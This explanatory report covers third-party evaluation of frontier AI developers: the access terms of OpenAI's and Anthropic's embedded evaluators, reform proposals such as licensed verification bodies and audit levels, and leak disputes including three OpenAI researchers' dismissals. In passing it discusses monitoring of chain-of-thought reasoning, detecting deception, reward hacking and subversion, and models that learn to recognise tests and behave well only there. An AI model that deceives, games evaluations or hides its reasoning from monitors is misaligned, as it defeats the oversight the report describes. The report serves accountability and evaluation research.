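| **Systems and models** | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, agreed provisionally | A handful of models; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Model internals during training runs |
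| **Payment** | None; METR takes no funding from AI companies | — | None; METR takes no funding from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| **Approval of staff** | — | — | — | OpenAI reviews and approves each person | — |
| **Contact with employees** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | — | — | — |
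| **Attestation of what employees say** | — | Needed for publication, unless Apollo can establish the point independently | — | — | — |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute cuts publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely unfavourable findings | Confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | Confidential information |
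| **Unreleased models** | — | Some access; publication rule — | — | Access to at least one internal-only model, but no published results on it | — |
| **Disputes** | Public objection to redactions; internal route — | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | — |
| **Conflicts and cooling-off** | No shares or financial dependence; separate from METR's other Anthropic work; cooling-off — | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest; length of cooling-off — | METR discloses remaining conflicts; length of cooling-off — | OpenAI screens staff for conflicts; length of cooling-off — | — |

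METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages employees to treat the team like colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but according to Clubic it generally tries to share the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

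Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio is on that tier, although it had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. It is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Only METR is on the top tier. Anthropic said it would consider promoting SecureBio after the review, so the lowest tier serves as a probation period in which the developer can veto a new evaluator's publications.

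Anthropic's standard of independence is also partly unclear. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or receive funding from it, while Clubic describes the condition as having no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, might meet Clubic's version but not Punto Informatico's.

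OpenAI's four agreements differ considerably. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, so it has more freedom than Apollo to pursue unexpected findings. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). It can also use some of its own tests and tools.

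Unlike the others, Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will publish what it learns along the way. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and notes a report by The Information that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. Such help may make models safer, but the public has less reason to treat it as an independent check.

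Under the attestation rule at OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish a claim on an employee's word alone. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo must find independent proof, such as a log, or obtain a formal statement from OpenAI that the remark is true before publishing it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects the company against misremembered or careless remarks, but it also means that an employee with damaging information and no documents can do little more than tell Apollo where to look.

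The other is the ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will study at least one such model and send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a serious discovery would reach someone with authority, but the public would not hear of it. Risks from internal use are a main reason for putting evaluators inside companies, and Transluce's right to describe its own working conditions is a poor substitute for publishing what it finds about those risks.

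### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Transluce, which benefits from the November programme, wrote in its announcement that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like" access that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

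Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, went further. Korbak thinks that embedded auditing works only if auditors really have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and that Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop quietly. Korbak was one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October and may have a grievance, but had also dealt with evaluators directly.

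OpenAI pointed to the lack of industry standards. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a procedure for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access "deep" and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that it expected the access to help evaluators "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

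Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House Accord. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced the programme but did not mention Altman's promise, and Mowshowitz reads this as a sign of retreat.

The November terms do not meet the pledge. An employee can talk to colleagues without first checking a list, and METR's position at Anthropic shows that a developer can offer terms much closer to the pledge. It is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned it. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, and has agreed with Transluce that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 with "broader and deeper" access, though the details are not final.

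The evaluators largely share the critics' view of what is missing. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation needs the access an employee has, including all relevant data and logs, even where a developer would rather hide something unfavourable. It signed anyway because it considered the pilot an ambitious first step, and it considers OpenAI's permission to explain the limits publicly essential to the deal. Transluce adds that embedded work can't replace other forms of public accountability. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions.

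If evaluators accept restricted access now, those early terms may become the norm. OpenAI says it wants to use lessons from these pilots to help establish best practice across the industry, and a developer that has already attracted four respected organisations with restricted access has less reason to offer more. The evaluators are betting that publishing what they were denied will lead developers to offer better terms. It helps that they can now point to Anthropic, a competitor that agreed to more.

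More basically, evaluators can report only the refusals they know about. If nobody tells Transluce that relevant training logs exist, it won't ask OpenAI for them, and its list of refused requests will look shorter than it should. Von Arx makes this point about interviews, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Free conversation with employees and access to internal messages are therefore worth more than most other things an evaluator can ask for. They are also what OpenAI has restricted most, and an evaluator that lacks them should be much less confident that its account of its own limits is complete.

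### Results so far

METR's list of publications up to 23 November 2026 includes no report labelled as the work of its new embedded teams at Anthropic or OpenAI. Its review of Anthropic's research speed appeared after the Anthropic team was embedded, but McCandlish described the review as a separate project that had begun well before. Transluce was due to start in early December, so its six weeks would run into January 2027. Apollo has promised two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on testing, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. It announced no start date, but its four months would end in mid-March at the earliest, even if the team began on the day of the announcement.

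## The critics' case for evaluators whom developers do not choose or control

METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all evaluated models for Anthropic or OpenAI by invitation. The developer also has to agree to the scope of the work and can decline to renew the arrangement. Critics think good conduct shouldn't depend on an invitation, however well both sides have behaved so far.

### Why goodwill may not be enough

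The argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back can interpret ambiguous evidence leniently with little risk, because outsiders can't check the evidence. Even if every evaluator resists that pressure, the developer can invite the ones whose methods tend to find fewer problems. Kalkar and colleagues therefore object that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has also pointed to evaluators' contracts with the companies they test as a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

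In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve the term "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review. They call reviewers who do have one "second-party", though they accept that the line can blur in practice. By this definition, the embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI are second parties, whoever pays them.

METR and Redwood acknowledged that the pressure affected how they wrote their Hugging Face report, which is some evidence that it is real. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, points out that one evaluator on METR's November review of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time. METR could still answer no to AEF-1's question about current employment. Scientific journals often look further back. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the four years before an author submits a paper.

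METR's own policy is to judge a conflict of interest by whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests applying that test to an imagined case in which oil companies' investors fund the charities that pay for the companies' evaluators.

This is evidence of motive, which is weaker than evidence that an evaluator changed a finding. Evaluators also differ in how much they need developers. In the discussion of a blog post, *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood wrote that Redwood would not want to lose its official relationships with developers but would survive without them.

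Critics disagree about how much of the present system to keep. Kalkar and colleagues come closest to abolishing it. They would take the choice of evaluator away from developers wherever the law requires verification, and they see the growing focus on embedded evaluators as an early sign that the industry is capturing the field. Others would build on what exists. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum welcomes the developers' invitations and asks for better terms, and the auditing proposal below treats current evaluations as the lowest of several levels. None of these critics would stop developers from testing their own models.

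### Verification organisations under public oversight

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. In the version that Kalkar and colleagues propose, lawmakers decide which systems need checking and a separate oversight body decides which organisations qualify. An administrator assigns a qualified organisation to each job and pays it from a fund that companies must pay into.

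The IVO writes down its questions, methods and the evidence it needs before testing begins, and the oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate. If the developer objects to a request, it must propose an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If evidence is still missing at the end, the IVO can report that it could not reach a conclusion, so a developer can't pass by withholding records. The developer and the oversight body receive the full report, while the public gets a statement of the result, its scope and its limits. Regulators and courts then decide how to act on the result.

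An evaluator that the developer doesn't choose or control loses its main reason to please the developer, because the developer no longer decides whether the evaluator gets more work. But the developer still has a reason to hide information, and an arbitrator can't rule on records that the evaluator doesn't know to request.

How far independent verification organisations (IVOs) would address the critics' concerns depends on which version of the scheme a legislature adopts. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl criticises a version from Fathom, the non-profit that Andrew Freedman runs. Under that version, the government sets safety standards and licenses IVOs, and developers that opt in get partial protection from lawsuits if an IVO certifies them. The developer still chooses its evaluator, which is the critics' central complaint. California's new law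 on IVOs doesn't oblige any developer to use one.

### Professional auditors and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession modelled partly on financial auditing. The paper, whose many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. An auditor might establish that a company's public chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards.

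The paper uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much a reader can rely on them. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates are projections made in January 2026. The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would come soon.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
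| **AAL-2** | Months; internal documents, some training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3** | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
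| **AAL-4** | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. By their description of AAL-2, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are too short. Apollo's four months are long enough, but AAL-2 also covers company practices well beyond the four claims Apollo will assess.

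The grades make it harder for a company to pass off a shallow check as a thorough one. The proposal also addresses auditors' personal conflicts of interest. People moving between companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company, but other team members could keep theirs if they disclosed them, because so many experts own shares that a full ban might leave too few auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and exclude any evaluator who holds shares directly or has an immediate family member who does.

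An "auditor of auditors" would inspect the work and could withdraw an auditor's credentials. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Auditors would then have reason to fear writing a careless favourable report, as well as a critical one that the developer dislikes. But at the two lower levels, the developer may still choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and call for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors, but they require outside payment only from AAL-3 upwards.

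Certifying individual evaluators would do less than having someone other than the developer choose them. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, the business of checking and vouching for AI systems. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical, legal and risk-management skills, but disagreed about who should certify them. Groves and colleagues favour modular certificates for different specialisms, backed by shared professional norms, but conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet". A certificate can show that an evaluator is competent, and the risk of losing it may discourage bad work, but it doesn't change who hires the evaluator.

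### Legal protection for testers nobody invited

Some researchers test models without asking the developer. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice in order to report the fault may be breaking the developer's terms of service, and could lose the account or be sued. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected such work. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action and loss of access.

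Software security researchers already have legal protections for their testing. At a workshop in October 2024, the lawyer and policy specialist Harley Geiger argued that the law should also explicitly cover tests for other faults, such as discrimination and harmful output, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow responsible disclosure rules and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise most of these protections without waiting for legislation.

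Critics also worry about hired auditors, who are usually much poorer than the companies they assess. If an honest report caused a developer's share price to fall, the developer might sue, and that threat could lead auditors to refuse to assess the riskiest systems. But if a law protects the auditor and the auditor's approval protects the developer, nobody may be liable when the system causes harm. Critics therefore want any protection to be narrow.

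A safe harbour reduces the fear of retaliation, and it is the only one of these proposals that lets people investigate without being selected. But it doesn't give anyone access to a model, so uninvited testers generally have to wait for the public release, and they can't examine training records or models that a company uses only internally. It also doesn't give anyone a reason to fund the work.

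### Separating evaluators from campaigners

Evaluators can also have a financial interest in the rules. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that many prominent evaluation groups share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' income. He gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht writes that the conflict was eventually remedied but arguably reduced political support for the bill.

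Leicht proposes separating "doing good evals" from "obligating others to order evals". Evaluators would become ordinary businesses, less attached to a cause. Government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test.

The proposal would weaken the suspicion that evaluators exaggerate dangers to create demand for their services. Alarming results would still be attractive, because Leicht says they bring publicity to evaluators and make developers' products look powerful. A commercial evaluator would also have to please its customers, so the proposal depends on those customers being public bodies rather than developers. Leicht himself calls the move to a for-profit field treacherous.

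The concern also applies to the other reformers, because some people behind the IVO and auditing proposals work for organisations that could gain business from them. This is a reason for someone else to write the final rules, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

### Objections to the critics' case

There may not be enough qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred worked full-time on safety evaluations of advanced AI, with METR employing roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo 15 to 20. An administrator choosing from such a small pool would often have little real choice. Conflicts are also hard to avoid: Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman notes, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. (The public announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.)

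Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, combining specialists with large accounting firms, and giving recent company employees narrow technical roles. These steps would slowly enlarge the pool of evaluators. They would do less to address what Kalkar and colleagues, quoting the Center for Democracy and Technology, call a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share friends, networks and ideas about risk.

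Wider access would also make developers more worried about leaks, because a developer that can't choose its evaluators may have to admit people it distrusts. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, a developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. The oversight body would check each IVO's security, and IVOs that mishandled information could lose their licence. Brundage and colleagues also suggest on-site work, monitored devices and secure computing environments where neither side can see the other's confidential material. Anthropic and the British institute have tried such environments, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection is enough.

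Public overseers can be captured too. A government might underfund the oversight body or fill it with political allies, and companies might offer its staff better jobs. Scholl doubts that experts can keep facts separate from politics, and notes that vaccines have come under political attack despite the evidence that they are safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

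Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members, draw money from varied sources, and give people from outside the AI and auditing industries a large share of the seats. Kalkar and colleagues would consider a non-governmental overseer, like the body that accredits American engineering degrees. These are reasonable protections against a hostile government, but they don't help much if the government is uninterested. An overseer with legal powers needs a government willing to create it, and President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", CNBC reported. Until such an overseer exists, Brundage and colleagues would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, who may not demand much.

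The most damaging objection is that licensed auditors might compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-certified agencies to rate bundles of loans. Scholl writes that if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. An agency would have lost business at once by being strict, but risked punishment for leniency only years later. Scholl expects licensed auditors to behave the same way, meeting the government's minimum while competing on speed and cost.

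This is a strong argument against the Fathom scheme. Kalkar and colleagues tell the same history but conclude that companies should lose the power to choose their evaluators. Scholl answers that random assignment would end the competition that was supposed to make independent verification organizations (IVOs) improve their methods. Kalkar and colleagues can partly answer this, because the administrator in their proposal need not assign work at random. IVOs could submit detailed plans with their bids, and the administrator would consider technical quality and past performance before comparing prices.

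That works only if the administrator can recognise a good evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside a test's particular settings. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many methods still lack validation and would phase in requirements as the science improves, but this leaves the problem unsolved in the early years. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This could expose a lenient or careless auditor, but two auditors using the same faulty method would probably agree.

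## Whether outside access leads to leaks

Developers' main objection to wider access is that their secrets will leak. For a secret to leak through an evaluator, someone at the developer has to share it, which is often a legitimate part of the work, and the evaluator has to pass it on. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after investigating a suspected leak of this kind. Its public statements at the time included no evidence that anyone had shared a secret with an evaluator or that an evaluator had passed one on.

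### The dismissals at OpenAI

The suspected leak concerned the design of OpenAI's models. Since late 2024, the company's reasoning models have written out a chain of thought, which staff can read to catch misbehaviour. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it out might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper that urged developers to keep this reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI, and by 2026 all three were working on safety there.

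A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. That summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

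Greenblatt was also working on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, as a contractor METR had hired to help analyse the logs. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the team suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the three researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three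 to meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October it cited a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter the day before, in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. Neither statement identified the information, who had received it or which rule the researchers had broken.

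OpenAI was also unclear about whether the dismissals were related to evaluators. On 1 October, it said the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A week later, Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

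The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, and only verbally. The table combines their accounts from the Hindustan Times, KJZZ, The Indian Express and Forlini's article.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job; he believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents | It had not approved Signal, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals |
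| **Balesni** | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and the stated reason was a pretext | The dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out |
| **Wang** | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had the access from earlier work and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake, reported it and told nobody else what it said | It had no problem with the access itself |

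OpenAI's response to Wang does not make clear what the company did object to. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers denied being the source for The Information's article. In their letter, they said they had followed the company's norms at the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

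Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. The three researchers, who were accused of giving him OpenAI's confidential information, say they never shared it with anyone outside the company. Redwood and METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, both said they take confidentiality seriously. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

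Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after a leak investigation, that at least one of them had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt about work, and that the company had not approved the app. The allegations that any of them gave Greenblatt a secret, or that he passed one to a reporter, are unproven. So is the researchers' claim that OpenAI wanted to punish them for their views on safety. Balesni himself has suggested a more innocent explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

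The researchers could also have broken a rule without leaking anything. If OpenAI required staff to use approved channels, a harmless message on Signal would break its policy. The phrase "outside established company procedures" could describe that message or the theft of a model's design. Mowshowitz similarly points out that "mishandling" can cover a wide range of conduct. He writes that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record, but he accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself.

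The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is reasonable, since a phone thief can't read deleted messages. But an employee who deletes a conversation with an evaluator also deletes the best evidence that the conversation was innocent. An approved channel that kept a record would have protected both sides better.

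### Whether employees still talk to evaluators

After the dismissals, Korbak said former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on". These statements come from people in a dispute with OpenAI and don't show how many employees feel this way. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

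Employees have reason to be cautious even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. They know that the company dismissed its main contact with METR, who says it told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. They don't know what he is supposed to have done wrong, so they can't tell which conversations are safe, and the easiest course is to have none. In the letter, which Mowshowitz quotes, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

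They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it didn't end that work. Apollo's list of authorised employees is clearer than what Korbak had to work with, but it is little help to someone who wants to report a problem without the company knowing. Whistleblower law may protect some of these employees, though those who are unsure whether it does may still stay silent.

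An evaluator such as Transluce can disclose redactions and list the requests that OpenAI refused, but it can't identify the engineers who decided not to mention something.

### Earlier cases

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Citing one person with knowledge of the situation, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was a memo he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing confidential information. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed in retaliation for taking security concerns to the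 board.

The recipients were outside researchers, but the sources don't describe them as testing a model for OpenAI, so this isn't an example of a leak by an evaluator. Balesni also says he removed sensitive details before sharing his proposal, Associated Press (2026) reported. The case illustrates how an employee and a company can honestly disagree about whether an edited document still contains a secret. Asking the company to approve the edited version in writing would prevent many of these disagreements, but it would also let the company delay or block a document it merely disliked.

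A clearer failure of outside access happened at Anthropic in April 2026. The company considered its Claude Mythos model dangerously good at hacking and offered it only to selected partners, including Apple and Amazon. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private Discord channel gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, using the login of a member who worked as a contractor for the company. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) adds that they guessed the model's online location using information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI start-up.

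Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence of the group's access. The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the outside vendor's systems. Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

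The reports don't describe the contractor as an evaluator, but many evaluators also reach unreleased models by logging in from outside. A developer could reduce the risk by accepting logins only from approved devices or networks, closing the account when the work ends, and watching for unusual use. These precautions would have been more useful here than publication review, because nobody had to publish anything for unintended users to get access to the model.

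### Leaks with no evaluator involved

Employees can leak secrets without help from outsiders. While OpenAI was dealing with the three researchers, it found a hidden recorder in one of its conference rooms. The Department of Justice announced charges against an OpenAI employee for using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026).

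The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), citing the criminal complaint, reports that the recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where it was found on 30 September. Cameras had recorded the employee, an engineer, near the room nearly a dozen times that month, although he wasn't authorised to use it. A camera that the company added later allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices, but no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. No court has yet tested these allegations, and the complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

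Employees also take what they know to competitors. Gizmodo recounts that when the AI start-up Thinking Machines dismissed its technology chief, Barret Zoph, sources close to the company told Wired he had allegedly shared confidential information with its rivals. OpenAI hired him the same day. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo to staff that two days before his dismissal, Zoph had told Thinking Machines' founder he was thinking of leaving. Simo's timeline suggests that the accusation may have been related to his departure, but doesn't show whether it was true.

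Keeping evaluators out would not have prevented either incident. The Mythos case did depend on access from outside the company, but the contractor was there to work for Anthropic, not to check on it.

### When developers see the evaluator's tests

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. When an evaluator tests a model through an API, the questions and the model's answers pass through the developer's computers. If the developer stores them and later trains a model on them, that model may do well on the test because it has seen the questions before. This could happen by accident if a program that collects old queries for training picks up the evaluator's questions along with everyone else's.

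Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions about dangerous biology, and a model can answer 60 per cent of them. If the developer trains it on 50 of the questions and it then gets all 50 right, its expected score rises to 70 per cent. The model would look more dangerous than it is, which the developer is unlikely to want. The developer has more to gain from seeing tests of behaviour. A model trained on an evaluator's honesty scenarios may learn to be honest in those scenarios and still lie to customers. A developer could also teach a model to refuse the evaluator's exact biology questions, which would make it look safe even if it still answered reworded versions of them.

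An evaluator would struggle to prove that a developer had trained on its questions, because the evidence would be in the developer's training data. The argument over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, was partly about what the company could see. The contract passages that OpenAI published in 2025 mostly concern what evaluators must keep secret. An evaluator needs an equally explicit promise from the developer about how it will handle the evaluator's questions. It also needs technical protections, since it can't easily check whether the developer keeps that promise.

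| Defence | How it works | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access logging** | The developer's systems record who opened the evaluator's queries, and when | Staff reading the tests without leaving a trace | Copying itself; tampering by whoever controls the log |
| **Zero data retention** | The developer deletes each question and answer once the model has responded | Later training on stored questions; staff reading them weeks afterwards | Copying while the model is running; exceptions in the agreement |
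| **Private test set** | The evaluator never publishes the questions, and keeps the answers and scoring on its own computers | A model learning the test from the internet; the developer seeing the official answers | The developer seeing the questions once the evaluator uses them |
| **Randomised test set** | A program changes names, numbers and other details for each run | A model passing by memorising particular answers | Training on the general type of task; a model recognising that it is in a test |

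Some of these defences conflict with the developer's own security. After an incident like the one involving Mythos, the developer would want to know what the intruders asked the model, but if it had agreed to zero data retention, it would have no record. It could instead keep the account name, the time and the number of queries, and delete only their content. That would help it notice a stolen login, although it would know less about what the thief did.

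Keeping a test private also becomes less effective as the test is used. Once an evaluator has sent its questions to a developer that stores them, it should assume that the developer's next model may have been trained on them. To check, it can divide its questions at random into two sets before the first test and hold one back. Suppose it uses 100 questions on this year's model and keeps another 100 for the next. If the next model scores 80 per cent on the old set and 62 per cent on the unused one, the 18-point gap is nearly three times the standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance) of about 6 points. That is good evidence that the model has learned from the old questions, though it doesn't show whether the developer trained on them deliberately. Testing with the second set exposes it too, so the evaluator has to keep writing new questions.

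Randomising works better for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour. A program can easily change the quantities in a chemistry problem so that a model has to solve it again. If training on many versions teaches the model to do that kind of chemistry, a high score is accurate because the model has the ability. In a test of behaviour, the program might change the name of the company and the files that the model could secretly delete. But a model that has seen hundreds of such stories might learn to recognise them and behave well only in those cases. To catch this, an evaluator needs new kinds of scenario or evidence from the model's ordinary use inside the developer's company.

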